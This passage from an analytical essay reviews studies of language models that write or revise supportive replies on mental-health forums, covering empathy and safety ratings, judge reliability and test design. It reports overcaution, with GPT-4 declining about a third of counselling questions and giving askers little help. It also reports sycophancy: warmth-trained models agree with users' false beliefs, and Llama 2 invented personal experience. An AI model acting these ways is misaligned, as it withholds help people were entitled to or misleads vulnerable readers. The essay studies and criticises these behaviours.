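On actionability, by contrast, GPT-5-nano's rating fell by 0.07 while the drafting model's rose by 0.20, so the drafting model's deficit shrank from 0.35 to 0.08. This change is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The training data also gives reason to expect it. The pairs for the second round came from first-phase ratings, in which GPT-5-nano had its largest lead on actionability, so many of the pairs must have rewarded practical advice. The drafting model seems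 to have learned from the human ratings to give more of it, while its perceived empathy was already high.

### Close is not the same as equal

In the second phase, the drafting model did not differ significantly from GPT-5-nano except in readability. A non-significant difference means that the data are compatible with no difference at all, but they may also be compatible with one that matters. The published figures are enough to work out the range. A paired t-statistic is the average difference $d$ divided by its standard error, so the approximate 95% interval is

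$$d \pm 1.96\,\frac{|d|}{|t|}.$$

For connection, $d$ is 0.094 and $t$ is 1.208, which gives a standard error of 0.078. The same calculation for the other two qualities gives:

| | Drafting model minus GPT-5-nano | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | +0.07 | −0.06 to 0.20 |
| Connection | +0.09 | −0.06 to 0.25 |
| Actionability | −0.08 | −0.22 to 0.05 |

To claim that two systems are equally good, a researcher should decide beforehand what size of difference is too small to matter, then check that the whole interval for the difference falls within that limit. The drafting model passes this test on all three qualities if the limit is a quarter of a point, but fails on all three if it is a tenth. The true intervals are probably somewhat wider, because each participant contributed several ratings and a generous participant gives high ratings throughout.

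The two systems are close, at least on these posts. But GPT-5-nano is the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, and larger models might have done better with the same participants.

### Length and the questionnaire

Longer responses may get better ratings just because they are longer. Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues (2024), in *EmPO*, guarded against this when they trained Zephyr-7B, a relative of Mistral, to reply empathetically in everyday conversations. They compared the trained model with the original, and also with the original limited to replies about as long as those people had written. An automatic measure based on EPITOME showed how far each model's use of the three mechanisms differed from that of the human replies:

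| Model | Average difference from human replies |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.055 |
| Original with a length limit | 0.786 |
| After SFT | 0.773 |
| After SFT and DPO | 0.701 |

The length limit alone produced 95% of the improvement seen with SFT. Nearly all of its effect was on explorations, probably because longer replies have more room for questions. Without this control, most of the improvement would have looked like a result of training. DPO led to a further improvement, mainly in emotional reactions, that the length limit can't explain.

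Length could have affected the drafting model's ratings too, but it can't easily explain the model's lead over the comments. In Kim and colleagues' linguistic comparison, GPT-5-nano's responses were shorter than the comments, yet participants rated GPT-5-nano far higher, though the comments they rated may have had a different average length. Length is a bigger concern when comparing the two models, because the drafting model wrote about twice as many words as GPT-5-nano and got about the same ratings. It might fall behind if both had to write at the same length.

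Another problem with the second phase is that participants judged the model by the same five statements used to produce its latest training data. Kim and colleagues used separate posts for training and evaluation, so the model can't have memorised good answers. But it could still have learned to suit the questionnaire, for instance by opening with a summary of the post, which would earn agreement that it acknowledges the post.

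The first phase is therefore the cleaner test, because the model had not yet learned from any ratings when participants gave it 4.36 for empathy. To find out whether the second round improved the model more generally, researchers could ask new participants different questions, such as whether they would have felt understood if they had written the post.

### Preferred revisions that lose the writer's voice

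In the test of the model that revises drafts, participants chose between an original comment and a revision of it. They preferred the revision in 173 of 211 comparisons (82.0%) when it came from the revising model, and in 182 of 213 (85.4%) when it came from GPT-5-nano. The difference of 3.4 percentage points has a 95% interval from about 10 points in GPT-5-nano's favour to 4 points in the revising model's favour. Participants compared each revision only with the original, so the test doesn't show which model's revisions they would have preferred, and the revisions could differ a great deal in quality despite the similar results.

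Participants also rated whether the revision was consistent with the original, again from 1 to 5:

| | GPT-5-nano | Revising model |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent in content | 3.10 | 2.89 |
| Consistent in style | 2.71 | 2.67 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that their model preserves the original meaning and style about as well as GPT-5-nano does. Neither does it well. On this scale 3 is neutral, so participants were undecided about whether the meaning was preserved and leaned towards disagreeing that the style was. That is a serious shortcoming in a tool meant to help people express themselves in their own voice. It also means that the 82% partly measures how much participants liked text the model had added.

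### When experts preferred human comments

Alghamdi and colleagues had found almost the reverse with older models. They took 141 posts from RedditESS and had Google's Gemma 7B, Meta's Llama 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo each write a supportive comment. Three expert annotators compared these with human comments on the same posts and judged which offered more effective support:

| Judgement | Posts | Share |
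|---|---|---|
| Human comments better | 49 | 34.75% |
| Model responses better | 21 | 14.89% |
| Equally good | 34 | 24.11% |
| No agreement among the annotators | 37 | 26.24% |

Human comments won on 70% of the 70 posts that had a winner. The annotators saw the replies in random order and knew that some came from models, but not which ones. Alghamdi and colleagues concede that differences in style may have revealed which replies the models wrote.

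The annotators' remarks suggest why the models lost. They found many of the models' responses overly dramatic or patronising, with stock phrases repeated from post to post. Llama 2 sometimes claimed a background it could not have, such as having worked as a first responder. Human comments could be harsh or self-centred, but they also drew on real experience, and even a comment with swearing could come across as sincere. The annotators credited the models with consistently acknowledging the poster's difficulties, the quality described in Kim and colleagues' empathy statement.

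It is tempting to explain the different results by progress in language models, and that is probably part of it, since GPT-5-nano appeared about two years after the models in RedditESS. But the two studies differ in almost every other respect as well:

| | RedditESS | Drafting model |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Three subject experts | 210 paid participants |
| Question | Which is the more effective support? | Agreement with five statements |
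| Human comments | Four per post, all of which the poster had answered | Comments from r/SuicideWatch |
| Models | From 2023 and early 2024 | GPT-5-nano and a trained Mistral |

The human comments in RedditESS had an advantage because the posters had found all of them worth answering and each post had four of them against three model responses. One good comment among the four may have been enough to win. Alternatively, experts may value fitting advice more than participants do when asked about warmth. Separating these explanations would require showing both kinds of rater the same replies and asking them the same question.

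Alghamdi and colleagues also compared Llama 2 before and after training on RedditESS. Annotators who did not know which version had written which response preferred the trained version in 71.6% of comparisons. If the comparison reused the same 141 posts, that is 101 wins, with an uncertainty of about 7 points either way, so these annotators did see a real improvement. Training on human comments may have reduced the drama and stock phrases that they disliked.

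But the result can't be credited to votes alone, because the training data also depended on a classifier and a sentiment model. Alghamdi and colleagues didn't test the model after SFT alone, so the comparison doesn't show what DPO contributed. They also didn't compare the trained model with human comments, which raters might still prefer even if the model beats its earlier self in seven comparisons out of ten.

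### When the poster is the rater

*Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* (Morris, Kouddous and colleagues, 2018) studies Koko, a support service where people describe a stressful situation to a chatbot, which passes it on to other users and brings back their replies. The person who described the situation rates each reply as good, ok or bad. This single rating doesn't isolate empathy, but it comes from the person the reply was meant to help.

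In their first study, the chatbot also offered a reply. It searched an archive of 72,785 posts for one that resembled the new post, and presented a reply to the old post as its own. It did so only when the match was close enough, which happened for roughly one post in ten. Posters rated 79.2% of 3,770 such replies as good or ok, but they rated replies that peers had written for them as good significantly more often.

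Some of the borrowed replies failed on small details. One assumed the wrong gender, although the two posts were otherwise very similar. Others contained a personal story that made no sense coming from a chatbot. A bystander could easily miss such errors, but the poster would notice them at once.

The second study tested whether users rate a reply differently depending on who they think wrote it. Morris and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 new users to two groups. Every user received a reply written by a peer, but a third were told that a robot had written it. Of the users who thought a peer had written the reply, 60.6% rated it as good, compared with 51.6% of those who were told it came from a robot. The quality of the replies can't explain this difference of 9 percentage points, which has a 95% interval of about 3 to 15.

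The chatbot introduced itself as only a robot that was still learning, which may explain part of the effect by lowering people's opinion of what followed. Morris and colleagues also couldn't check whether users believed this introduction. The experiment dates from January 2018, when far fewer people had talked to a capable chatbot, so the effect may now be smaller or larger.

If people still rate a reply lower when they know a model wrote it, participants' high ratings may overstate how much empathy posters would feel from the same reply. Kim and colleagues told participants in the study description that the examples came from online peer-support contexts, so some participants may have assumed that people wrote all the responses. Morris and colleagues suggest that part of the comfort comes from knowing that someone listened and took the time to write.

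Kim and colleagues intend their models as writing assistants, with a person deciding what to post. This leaves open whether the commenter should tell the poster about the model. A poster who isn't told may believe the commenter put care into writing the reply, when that care went into choosing a draft. Telling the poster may make them feel less understood. Nobody seems to have tested either case with the drafting model.

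### How far raters agree

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared how experts, crowdworkers and language models judged empathy across several rating schemes and sets of conversations. Experts agreed with each other most about clear, observable behaviour and less about more subjective qualities. Wherever they agreed substantially, language models' judgements were closer to theirs than crowdworkers' were.

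Raters can judge whether a response is actionable by looking for advice in it. Connection and warmth are far more subjective, so even experts might disagree about them. This is a problem for studies that rely on untrained participants. With enough participants, the average rating for connection can be precise and still differ from what experts would say, because averaging doesn't remove a tendency that the participants share.

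Training helps raters agree. The freelancers who applied EPITOME had no clinical role, but after up to an hour of training by phone and some practice, they agreed with each other more than the three experts in RedditESS did (0.69 against 0.42). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the freelancers looked for defined features while the experts judged whether a comment was effective support, so clear definitions may have mattered as much as training.

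To improve on the usual single question about empathy, Sotolar and colleagues hired participants with an education in psychology or social work and asked them separately whether each reply showed an understanding of the emotion, suited the situation, sounded natural and was engaging. Three people rated each of 135 examples from every source of replies. Separate ratings can reveal that a reply sounds natural but shows a misunderstanding of the emotion, which a single empathy rating would hide.

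Language models cost much less than human raters, and the 2025 comparison supports using them for qualities on which experts agree. Where experts disagree, there is no firm standard for checking a model's ratings. Sotolar and colleagues list known biases of model raters, including a preference for longer replies, for form over substance and for text from related models. GPT-5-nano would therefore be a poor choice to judge between its own responses and the drafting model's.

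A sensible way to limit costs when rating support-forum responses would be to have trained lay raters or a language model label observable features in thousands of them, such as whether a response names a feeling the poster described. Counsellors could check a few hundred of these labels and judge the qualities that are harder to label. To measure felt empathy, researchers would need posters to rate the replies they received, as Koko's users did. Researchers could start with posts about everyday stress, where asking for a rating carries less risk than on r/SuicideWatch.

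## How raters judge safety

The participants who rated empathy for Kim and colleagues also rated safety, and on average they considered the drafting model's responses safe. But lay raters can see some dangers much more easily than others. Take the cook who lost his job, has barely slept for two months and mentions in the last line of his post that he has stopped making plans. A response to him can fail in at least four ways:

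| Kind of safety | Question to ask | A response to the cook that fails |
|---|---|---|
| No harm in what it says | Does it recommend or claim anything dangerous? | Suggests long night drives when he can't sleep |
| No harm by omission | Does it leave out something he urgently needs? | Gives sound advice about sleep and passes over his last line |
| Clinical appropriateness | Would a professional accept this advice from someone who can't examine him? | Tells him which disorder he has and which medicine to ask for |
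| Effect on the poster | Is he safer after reading it, or in more danger? | Follows every guideline but reads like a form letter, so he never posts again |

A careful reader can often spot a dangerous suggestion in the response itself. To notice an omission, a rater has to work out from the post what a good response would contain. Judging whether a response is clinically appropriate takes professional knowledge, and nobody can find out how it affected the poster without hearing from them again.

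### The statement about safety

Participants rated how much they agreed that a response "avoids harmful, judgmental, or risky suggestions". All three adjectives describe suggestions, so the statement covers only harm in what a response says. A participant who took it literally would have to give full marks to sound advice about sleep, even if the response ignored the cook's last line. A low mark is also ambiguous, since it can mean dangerous advice or just a preachy tone.

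These are the average ratings, from 1 to 5, with intervals calculated from the published t-statistics:

| | Comments | GPT-5-nano | Drafting model | Drafting model minus GPT-5-nano (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 3.15 | 4.52 | 4.47 | −0.05 (−0.18 to 0.08) |
| Second phase | 2.95 | 4.59 | 4.49 | −0.10 (−0.23 to 0.02) |

The gap between the models' safety ratings went from 0.05 to 0.10 after the second DPO round. Neither gap is statistically significant, and a change that small could easily be chance. The round could hardly have taught the model much about safety, because its training pairs came from averages of all five first-phase ratings, and the two models differed less on safety than on the other four.

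Both models scored far above the comments, which averaged 2.95. That is close to neutral, and surprisingly low for a forum that Kim and colleagues chose partly for its safety-conscious norms. Most participants may have had no strong opinion about most comments, or they may have found half of them entirely safe and the other half alarming. Kim and colleagues report only averages, so we can't tell.

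Chandra and colleagues did not measure safety when they evaluated the models they trained on COPES. If every commenter had missed the cook's last line, a response that also missed it could still score well on all their measures, including those for emotional tone and for how similar its suggestions are to one another.

### The rule against crisis lines

Kim and colleagues deliberately instructed the revising model not to suggest a hotline or other crisis resource. They placed this rule under "Tone and Style", beside rules against clinical language, repetitive sympathy and emojis. Their example of what to avoid is a stock paragraph that directs people in immediate danger to emergency services or an American helpline. It is reasonable to keep that paragraph out of every comment, especially since an American number is useless to a poster in another country.

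The rule bans every mention of a crisis resource, however tactful, even when the poster is in immediate danger. Kim and colleagues could have asked the model to mention help only when the post gives a reason to, and in the commenter's own tone. Because GPT-5-nano's rewrites followed the same ban, the training data contains few if any good examples of such a mention.

Kim and colleagues describe the revising model as a way to make comments more supportive and "risk-sensitive", but they asked participants only about preference, content and style, so the evaluation could not have revealed a safety problem. A participant who found the mention of a crisis line cold may even have preferred a revision that removed it. Researchers could easily check how often revisions do this by taking a few hundred drafts that mention a crisis line and counting how many still mention it after revision.

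### Why averages hide rare failures

Participants gave 840 ratings in the first phase, or about 280 for each system if the three had equal shares. If one in a hundred of the drafting model's responses had been so harmful that it got a 1 instead of a 4.5, the model's average would have fallen by 0.035. That is about half the standard error of its difference from GPT-5-nano, and too small to notice in the averages. The gap of 0.10 in the second phase could mean that participants found the drafting model's responses generally slightly less safe, or that they gave about 3% of them the lowest mark.

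Counting harmful responses would be better than averaging, but even a perfect count leaves room for harm. If a system writes a harmful response with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent responses include none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ after a clean record is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\log 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

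Under the statistical rule of three, the true rate of harmful responses could still be as high as about 1% if raters find none in a sample of 280. If members of a forum asked the model for 10,000 drafts a year, up to about 100 could be harmful. To lower the limit on the rate to 0.1%, raters would have to check about 3,000 responses and find none harmful.

The real limit is probably higher, for three reasons. If several participants rated the same response, there were fewer than 280 different responses per system. The rule also assumes that raters recognise every harmful response. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to about 2%, and they may recognise fewer than half of harmful omissions. Failures may also be concentrated in certain kinds of post. If only 14 of the 280 posts hint at danger as indirectly as the cook's does, finding no failures on those 14 is compatible with a failure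 rate of 19% on such posts.

### What clinicians flagged

Clinicians have looked for harm in much more detail, though on a different website. In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from CounselChat, where therapists publicly answer anonymous questions. They recruited 100 licensed or professionally trained mental health practitioners in the United States to rate four answers to each question, one each from GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a therapist on the site. Five practitioners rated each answer, without being told that models had written some of them. When raters found medical advice, a factual error or toxic language, they copied the passage and explained what was wrong with it.

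| Answers from | Overall (1–5) | Empathy (1–5) | Medical advice | Toxicity (1–5, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.37 | 7% | 1.78 |
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 4.22 | 14% | 1.36 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 2.76 | 8% | 1.64 |
| Therapists on CounselChat | 2.60 | 2.72 | 17% | 2.56 |

"Medical advice" here means guidance that only a licensed professional should give, and "toxicity" includes dismissive and stigmatising language as well as harmful content.

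The therapists' answers did worst on every measure, even though they were popular. For each question, Li and colleagues had picked the most upvoted answer of up to 250 words, because they regarded upvotes as a sign of perceived helpfulness. The result shows that a qualified person's answer can get the most votes and still strike other professionals as dismissive or harmful. Nobody rated the less popular answers, so the result is not evidence that votes ranked the answers wrongly.

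A good overall rating did not guarantee safety. Practitioners liked Llama 3.3's answers best by a wide margin, but flagged twice as many of them for medical advice as GPT-4's. GPT-4 was flagged less often partly because it declined to answer in about a third of cases and recommended a professional instead. Declining avoids risky suggestions but gives the person who asked little help. The most common complaint about GPT-4's low-rated answers was that they were unclear or gave people nothing they could act on.

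The practitioners flagged recommendations of specific medicines, but also suggestions of mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy, which they thought a professional should tailor to the client. A forum member who says that mindfulness helped her has probably not harmed anyone, so the rates for medical advice are better evidence about clinical appropriateness than about harm.

How far the practitioners agreed depends on how closely one looks. For whole answers, agreement was high: Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.82 for overall quality and 0.72 for toxicity. (Li and colleagues did not calculate it for medical advice.) For single sentences, it was low:

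| Problem | Sentences that at least one practitioner flagged | Sentences that at least two flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 451 | 61 (14%) |
| Factual error | 453 | 102 (23%) |
| Toxic language | 453 | 111 (25%) |

These percentages somewhat understate the agreement, because some practitioners paraphrased a passage instead of copying it, and others may have quoted only one example of several. But ratings also varied with experience. On 64 answers that every experience group rated, practitioners with one to three years of counselling experience flagged medical advice 19% of the time, compared with 2% for those with five to ten years. A study that relies on two or three clinicians could therefore get quite different results depending on whom it recruits.

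### Language models as safety judges

Li and colleagues also had nine language models judge the same answers by the same criteria, and most were far more generous than the practitioners. GPT-4 gave the therapists' answers 4.33 overall, compared with the practitioners' 2.60, and rated every group of answers as not toxic at all. The researchers then asked the models to copy out toxic passages. Seven of the nine found none of the 111 sentences that at least two practitioners had flagged. GPT-5, whose ratings were stricter, found one, and the most successful model found three. The models did better at finding medical advice, but even the best found only 17 of the 61 widely flagged sentences.

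This matters for the drafting model because its CounselBench scores come from a language model, GPT-4.1, not clinicians. Its toxicity score is a perfect 1.00, but language-model judges gave that score to nearly every answer, including those that practitioners considered harmful. Its factual consistency score of 3.98 out of 4 is about as uninformative.

Another problem with the comparison with other models is that GPT-4.1 seems to have judged the drafting model while GPT-4 judged its competitors. Kim and colleagues state that the same evaluator produced all the scores, but the scores they quote for GPT-4, Gemini and Llama are identical to those GPT-4 gave as a judge in CounselBench, where GPT-4.1 was not one of the nine judges. Changing the judge can change a score a great deal. GPT-4 gave Llama 3.3's answers 5.00 overall, and GPT-5 gave the same answers 3.92. The drafting model's lead of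 0.17 over GPT-4 in overall quality could therefore be due to the difference in judges alone.

The same is true of its worst result, the 10% of responses with medical advice. Language models tend to miss such advice, but GPT-4.1 can also be much stricter than clinicians, as a second part of Li and colleagues' work shows. Ten practitioners wrote 120 questions designed to provoke six specific failures, and nine models answered them. On the questions meant to provoke advice about medication, five other practitioners found such advice in 0% to 47% of responses, depending on the model. GPT-4.1's figures for responses to the same questions ranged from 25% to 97%. A clinical review of the drafting model might therefore find medical advice in more or less than 10% of responses.

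GPT-5 had the highest rate of the nine models, 47%, and it suggested specific therapy techniques in 85% of its responses to questions designed to elicit them. But it was also among the least judgemental. A newer model can evidently improve in tone while giving more advice that clinicians think a model shouldn't give, and a participant who mainly notices tone would call that model safer.

*CounselBench* covers a limited number of questions, and others have since compared judges on a larger scale. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compares expert and language-model ratings of responses from nine models. It draws on three counselling datasets, but ChatGPT had reworded the 260 sessions in one of them, so the human responses are not entirely in the counsellors' own words.

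### Questions written for one post

Judges have to interpret a broad question such as whether a response is toxic. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) used much narrower questions. The research team, which included a psychiatrist, reviewed ten clinical guidelines and therapy manuals, then wrote ten messages from imaginary clients about suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, delusions, mania, and obsessive-compulsive behaviour. For each message, they also wrote a yes-or-no question for judging whether a response is appropriate.

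Some of these questions cover harmful content in a response, such as information that someone at risk could misuse. Others cover omissions, such as failing to tell a client what is true when the client states a delusion.

GPT-4o and the Llama models responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time, even with a prompt that summarised the guidelines. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, and five commercial therapy chatbots did so about half the time. The models did well on mania and worst on delusions, where GPT-4o and the largest Llama model responded appropriately about 45% of the time. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, though the larger models in the study were not clearly safer than the smaller ones.

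On one of the delusion messages, every model invited the client to say more, and none corrected the false belief. The EPITOME scheme for expressed empathy counts such an invitation as exploration and awards points for it. The response would also be safe by Kim and colleagues' statement, because it contains no harmful suggestion. This item is debatable, since some clinicians might want to build trust before contradicting a client, but it shows how a response can seem caring and safe to a lay rater while failing a clinical standard.

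The narrow questions also made it easy for raters to agree. A mental health practitioner and a computer scientist classified 100 of GPT-4o's responses, and agreement between raters was 0.96 on Fleiss's kappa. GPT-4o then applied the questions to the rest, and Moore and colleagues considered it a good rater even though its own responses often failed. For the cook's post, a clinician might write the question "Does the response address his remark that he has stopped making plans?" A lay rater could answer that reliably but might not have noticed the remark unprompted.

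Ten messages cover only a small part of what matters, and the researchers emphasise that they did not intend them as a benchmark. A response can also pass the one question it is judged on and still be bad in other ways.

### Warmth and accuracy

Training a model to be warm may make it less safe in ways that people rating its warmth can't see. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real chatbot conversations and had each chatbot reply rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and a small Mistral model, on the rewritten pairs, then tested them on questions with verifiable answers.

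The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on medical exam questions. The gap depended on what else the user wrote:

| Question | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Without personal context | 6.8 points |
| With an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| With a false belief | 11 points |
| With a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

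Suppose the cook writes that he feels low, and adds that at least poor sleep can't do him any real harm. According to these results, a warm model is more likely than the original to agree with him, and its agreement may well sound comforting.

The researchers also ruled out some other explanations. Two models trained on the same conversations in a cold style did not become consistently less accurate, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause. The warm models mostly did as well as before on general tests of knowledge and mathematics. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, which means a common kind of safety test would have missed the problem.

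Kim and colleagues trained their revising model in a very similar way, on GPT-5-nano's rewrites, and the second DPO round for their drafting model rewarded empathy and connection, among other qualities. Both models' prompts also include instructions to be empathetic. Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructing a model to be warm can reduce its accuracy even without training, though less consistently than training does.

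The effect on either model could still be small. Most comments on a support forum contain few facts that could be wrong, and the experiments measured answers to exam and quiz questions, not support for someone in distress. Researchers could test this without human raters by giving the drafting model and the original Mistral the same medical questions, with and without a sentence expressing sadness.

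### What an adequate test would involve

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived safety, not the effect on people in distress, and they recommend expert review and human oversight before anyone uses such a system. A test that could support using such a system would need different posts, questions, raters and reporting of results.

The posts should include many by people in danger, from open statements to hints like the cook's. Before seeing any responses, clinicians would read each post and list what a response must not say and what it must include. Lay raters or a language model could then check thousands of responses against these lists, much as GPT-4o did for Moore and colleagues. Ten responses to each of 300 posts would give 3,000 responses, roughly enough to detect failures that occur once in a thousand responses if they are spread evenly across posts. If failures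 are concentrated in a few kinds of post, the number of posts matters more than the number of responses.

Clinicians would review every failure and a random sample of the passes. Several should read each response, because one may miss a problem that another notices. If each clinician independently had a 20% chance of flagging a given problem, two would both miss it 64% of the time, and five would all miss it 33% of the time. Researchers could also mix in some responses they know to be unsafe. If the reviewers caught only three quarters of these, a clean record on the real responses would be weaker evidence that they were safe.

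People who have been in a similar crisis should help to write the lists and judge the responses, because clinicians can't be sure how a response feels to its reader. To help with the dispute over crisis lines, they could compare a response that mentions no help, one that ends with a stock paragraph and one that brings up a helpline naturally, while clinicians judged which was safest. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk mental health conversations, draws on both groups. Its developers trained clinicians to apply a common rubric, calibrated their ratings, and involved people with lived experience in its development. Kivira Health, a company with staff among the authors, paid for the platform's engineering, so an independent replication would be useful.

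Raters also need to judge conversations of more than one turn, because a poster may reveal the danger only in a second message. Moore and colleagues placed some of their test messages after 50 or more turns of real therapy transcripts, which slightly improved the models' responses, but the messages did not follow naturally from the transcripts. Simulated clients can react to what the model writes. In *CARE-Bench* (2025), a Chinese counselling benchmark, language models talk to simulated clients based on real cases. Professional counsellors defined the principles that guide each client's behaviour. Simulations cannot show what happens to a real person afterwards, so measuring the effect on posters would require a separate study that follows them with their consent.

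For a writing assistant, the test should also include the commenter who decides what to post. Kim and colleagues rely on commenters as a safeguard, and they will certainly catch some bad drafts. But most commenters have no more clinical training than the participants who rated the responses. If a draft is warm but ignores the cook's last line, a commenter who also missed that line will probably post it. Researchers could give volunteers drafts with known omissions and count how many they correct.

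The results should list every serious failure with its type, its severity, and the kind of post the model was answering, described in general terms to protect posters. Forum moderators could use this list, but not the difference between 4.49 and 4.59, to decide whether to allow the tool or switch it off for certain posts.
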